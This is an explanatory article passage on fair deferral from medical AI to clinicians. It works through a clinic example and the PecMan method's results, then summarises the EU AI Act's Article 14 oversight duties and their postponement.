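For a case $x$, let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model is wrong and $h(x)$ the probability that the person is wrong. Let $k$ be the cost of the person's time, measured in errors. The rule that loses least is to pass the case to the person when

$$m(x) - h(x) > k.$$

A simpler version defers to a person whenever the model is unsure, regardless of whether the person would do better. If the model is overconfident about one group, it doesn't defer the cases it gets wrong in that group.

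Even the full rule can concentrate errors in one group. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin, and its doctor has time for only 100 of them. The software misdiagnoses 15% of the patients with light skin and 30% of those with dark skin. The doctor misdiagnoses 5% and 25%, respectively.

| | Errors, light skin | Errors, dark skin | Gap | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
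| Software diagnoses everyone | 15 | 30 | 15 points | 45 |
| Doctor sees the patients with light skin | 5 | 30 | 25 points | 35 |
| Doctor sees the patients with dark skin | 15 | 25 | 10 points | 40 |

The doctor prevents 10 errors among the patients with light skin but only 5 among those with dark skin. If the rule uses the doctor only when that lowers the error rate by more than a threshold set between 5 and 10 percentage points, it sends every patient with light skin to the doctor and leaves every patient with dark skin to the software. This division results in the fewest errors and the widest gap. Sending the patients with dark skin to the doctor instead would narrow the gap by 15 points but cause five more errors. Nobody in this example is prejudiced, and the rule may have been built without any record of skin tone, since it only has to predict where the doctor will be most useful.

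#### A fairness-aware method for medical images

Madras and colleagues proposed an early remedy, which penalises the system during training if false positive or false negative rates differ between groups. According to Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, this approach needs to know each patient's group when the system is in use, and hospitals may not have that information. Their own method, PecMan, uses group labels only in training, which has three stages:

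1. The researchers train a shared model to extract features from images, giving extra weight to difficult images and to groups whose errors differ most from the rest.
2. They add a separate classifier for each group, such as one trained on men's images and one on women's.
3. They train a gate that chooses, for each new image, which classifiers to use and whether to ask a clinician, along with a component that merges the answers. A limit on clinicians' workload sets the minimum share of the work that the AI must do.

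The gate routes each image based on its content, so it doesn't need the patient's sex or race as input. In a test on skin lesions with the workload split evenly, about 70% of the images it sent to classifiers went to the one trained on the patient's own sex.

Zhang and colleagues tested PecMan on four public image datasets. They scored each method on how well it ranked images with disease above images without disease, with 100 as a perfect score, and averaged the result over every division of work between AI and clinicians. They then lowered the score if the method worked better for one group than another. The table gives the lowered scores for three of the datasets, with the points lost to group differences in brackets.

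| | Ordinary model | Madras-style deferral | PecMan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, by sex | 90.5 (0.9) | 93.6 (0.4) | 97.2 (0.4) |
| Mammograms, by age | 84.2 (4.0) | 88.6 (3.4) | 89.7 (3.2) |
| Chest X-rays, by race | 90.3 (0.2) | 90.8 (0.1) | 92.2 (0.8) |

PecMan had the highest score on all four sets, 1.1 to 1.6 points ahead of the next best method. But the figures in brackets suggest that most of its lead comes from being more accurate for everyone, not from treating groups more equally. On chest X-rays, the penalty for racial differences lowered PecMan's score more than that of either of the other two methods. The ordinary model's score on the fourth set goes up after the penalty, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong, and small differences are weak evidence. Publishing each group's scores for every method would show where PecMan's lead comes from.

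A larger limitation is that the researchers simulated the clinicians, by taking the correct answers and changing a small share at random. The simulated clinicians were right 95% of the time on chest X-rays, whatever the patient's race, and 98% of the time on skin lesions, whatever the patient's sex. Their accuracy differed between groups only for mammograms. In the skin-disease experiment, real doctors were less accurate on dark skin and the AI wasn't, which is when deferral is most likely to harm one group. Zhang and colleagues present the simulation as a controlled way to compare methods, not as a model of how clinicians behave. The next test should use recorded diagnoses from doctors whose accuracy is known for each group.

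### What European law asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring and software that sorts CVs for recruitment as examples of high-risk uses.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The full list, which activeMind.legal reproduces, also requires that they be able to override or reverse the system's output and stop the system safely.

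None of this applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, came into force a few days earlier and postponed it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The first of these standards appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

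Awareness is a modest goal, since neither the physicians' course on AI nor the nearly identical listings in the rental experiment protected people from flawed advice. The listed abilities also address only excessive reliance. They would help a recruiter who accepts too many of the software's rejections, but they don't cover recruiters who turn down good applicants the software recommended, or who do so more often for one group. To find those recruiters, an employer would have to record each recommendation and final decision, and compare overrides by group.
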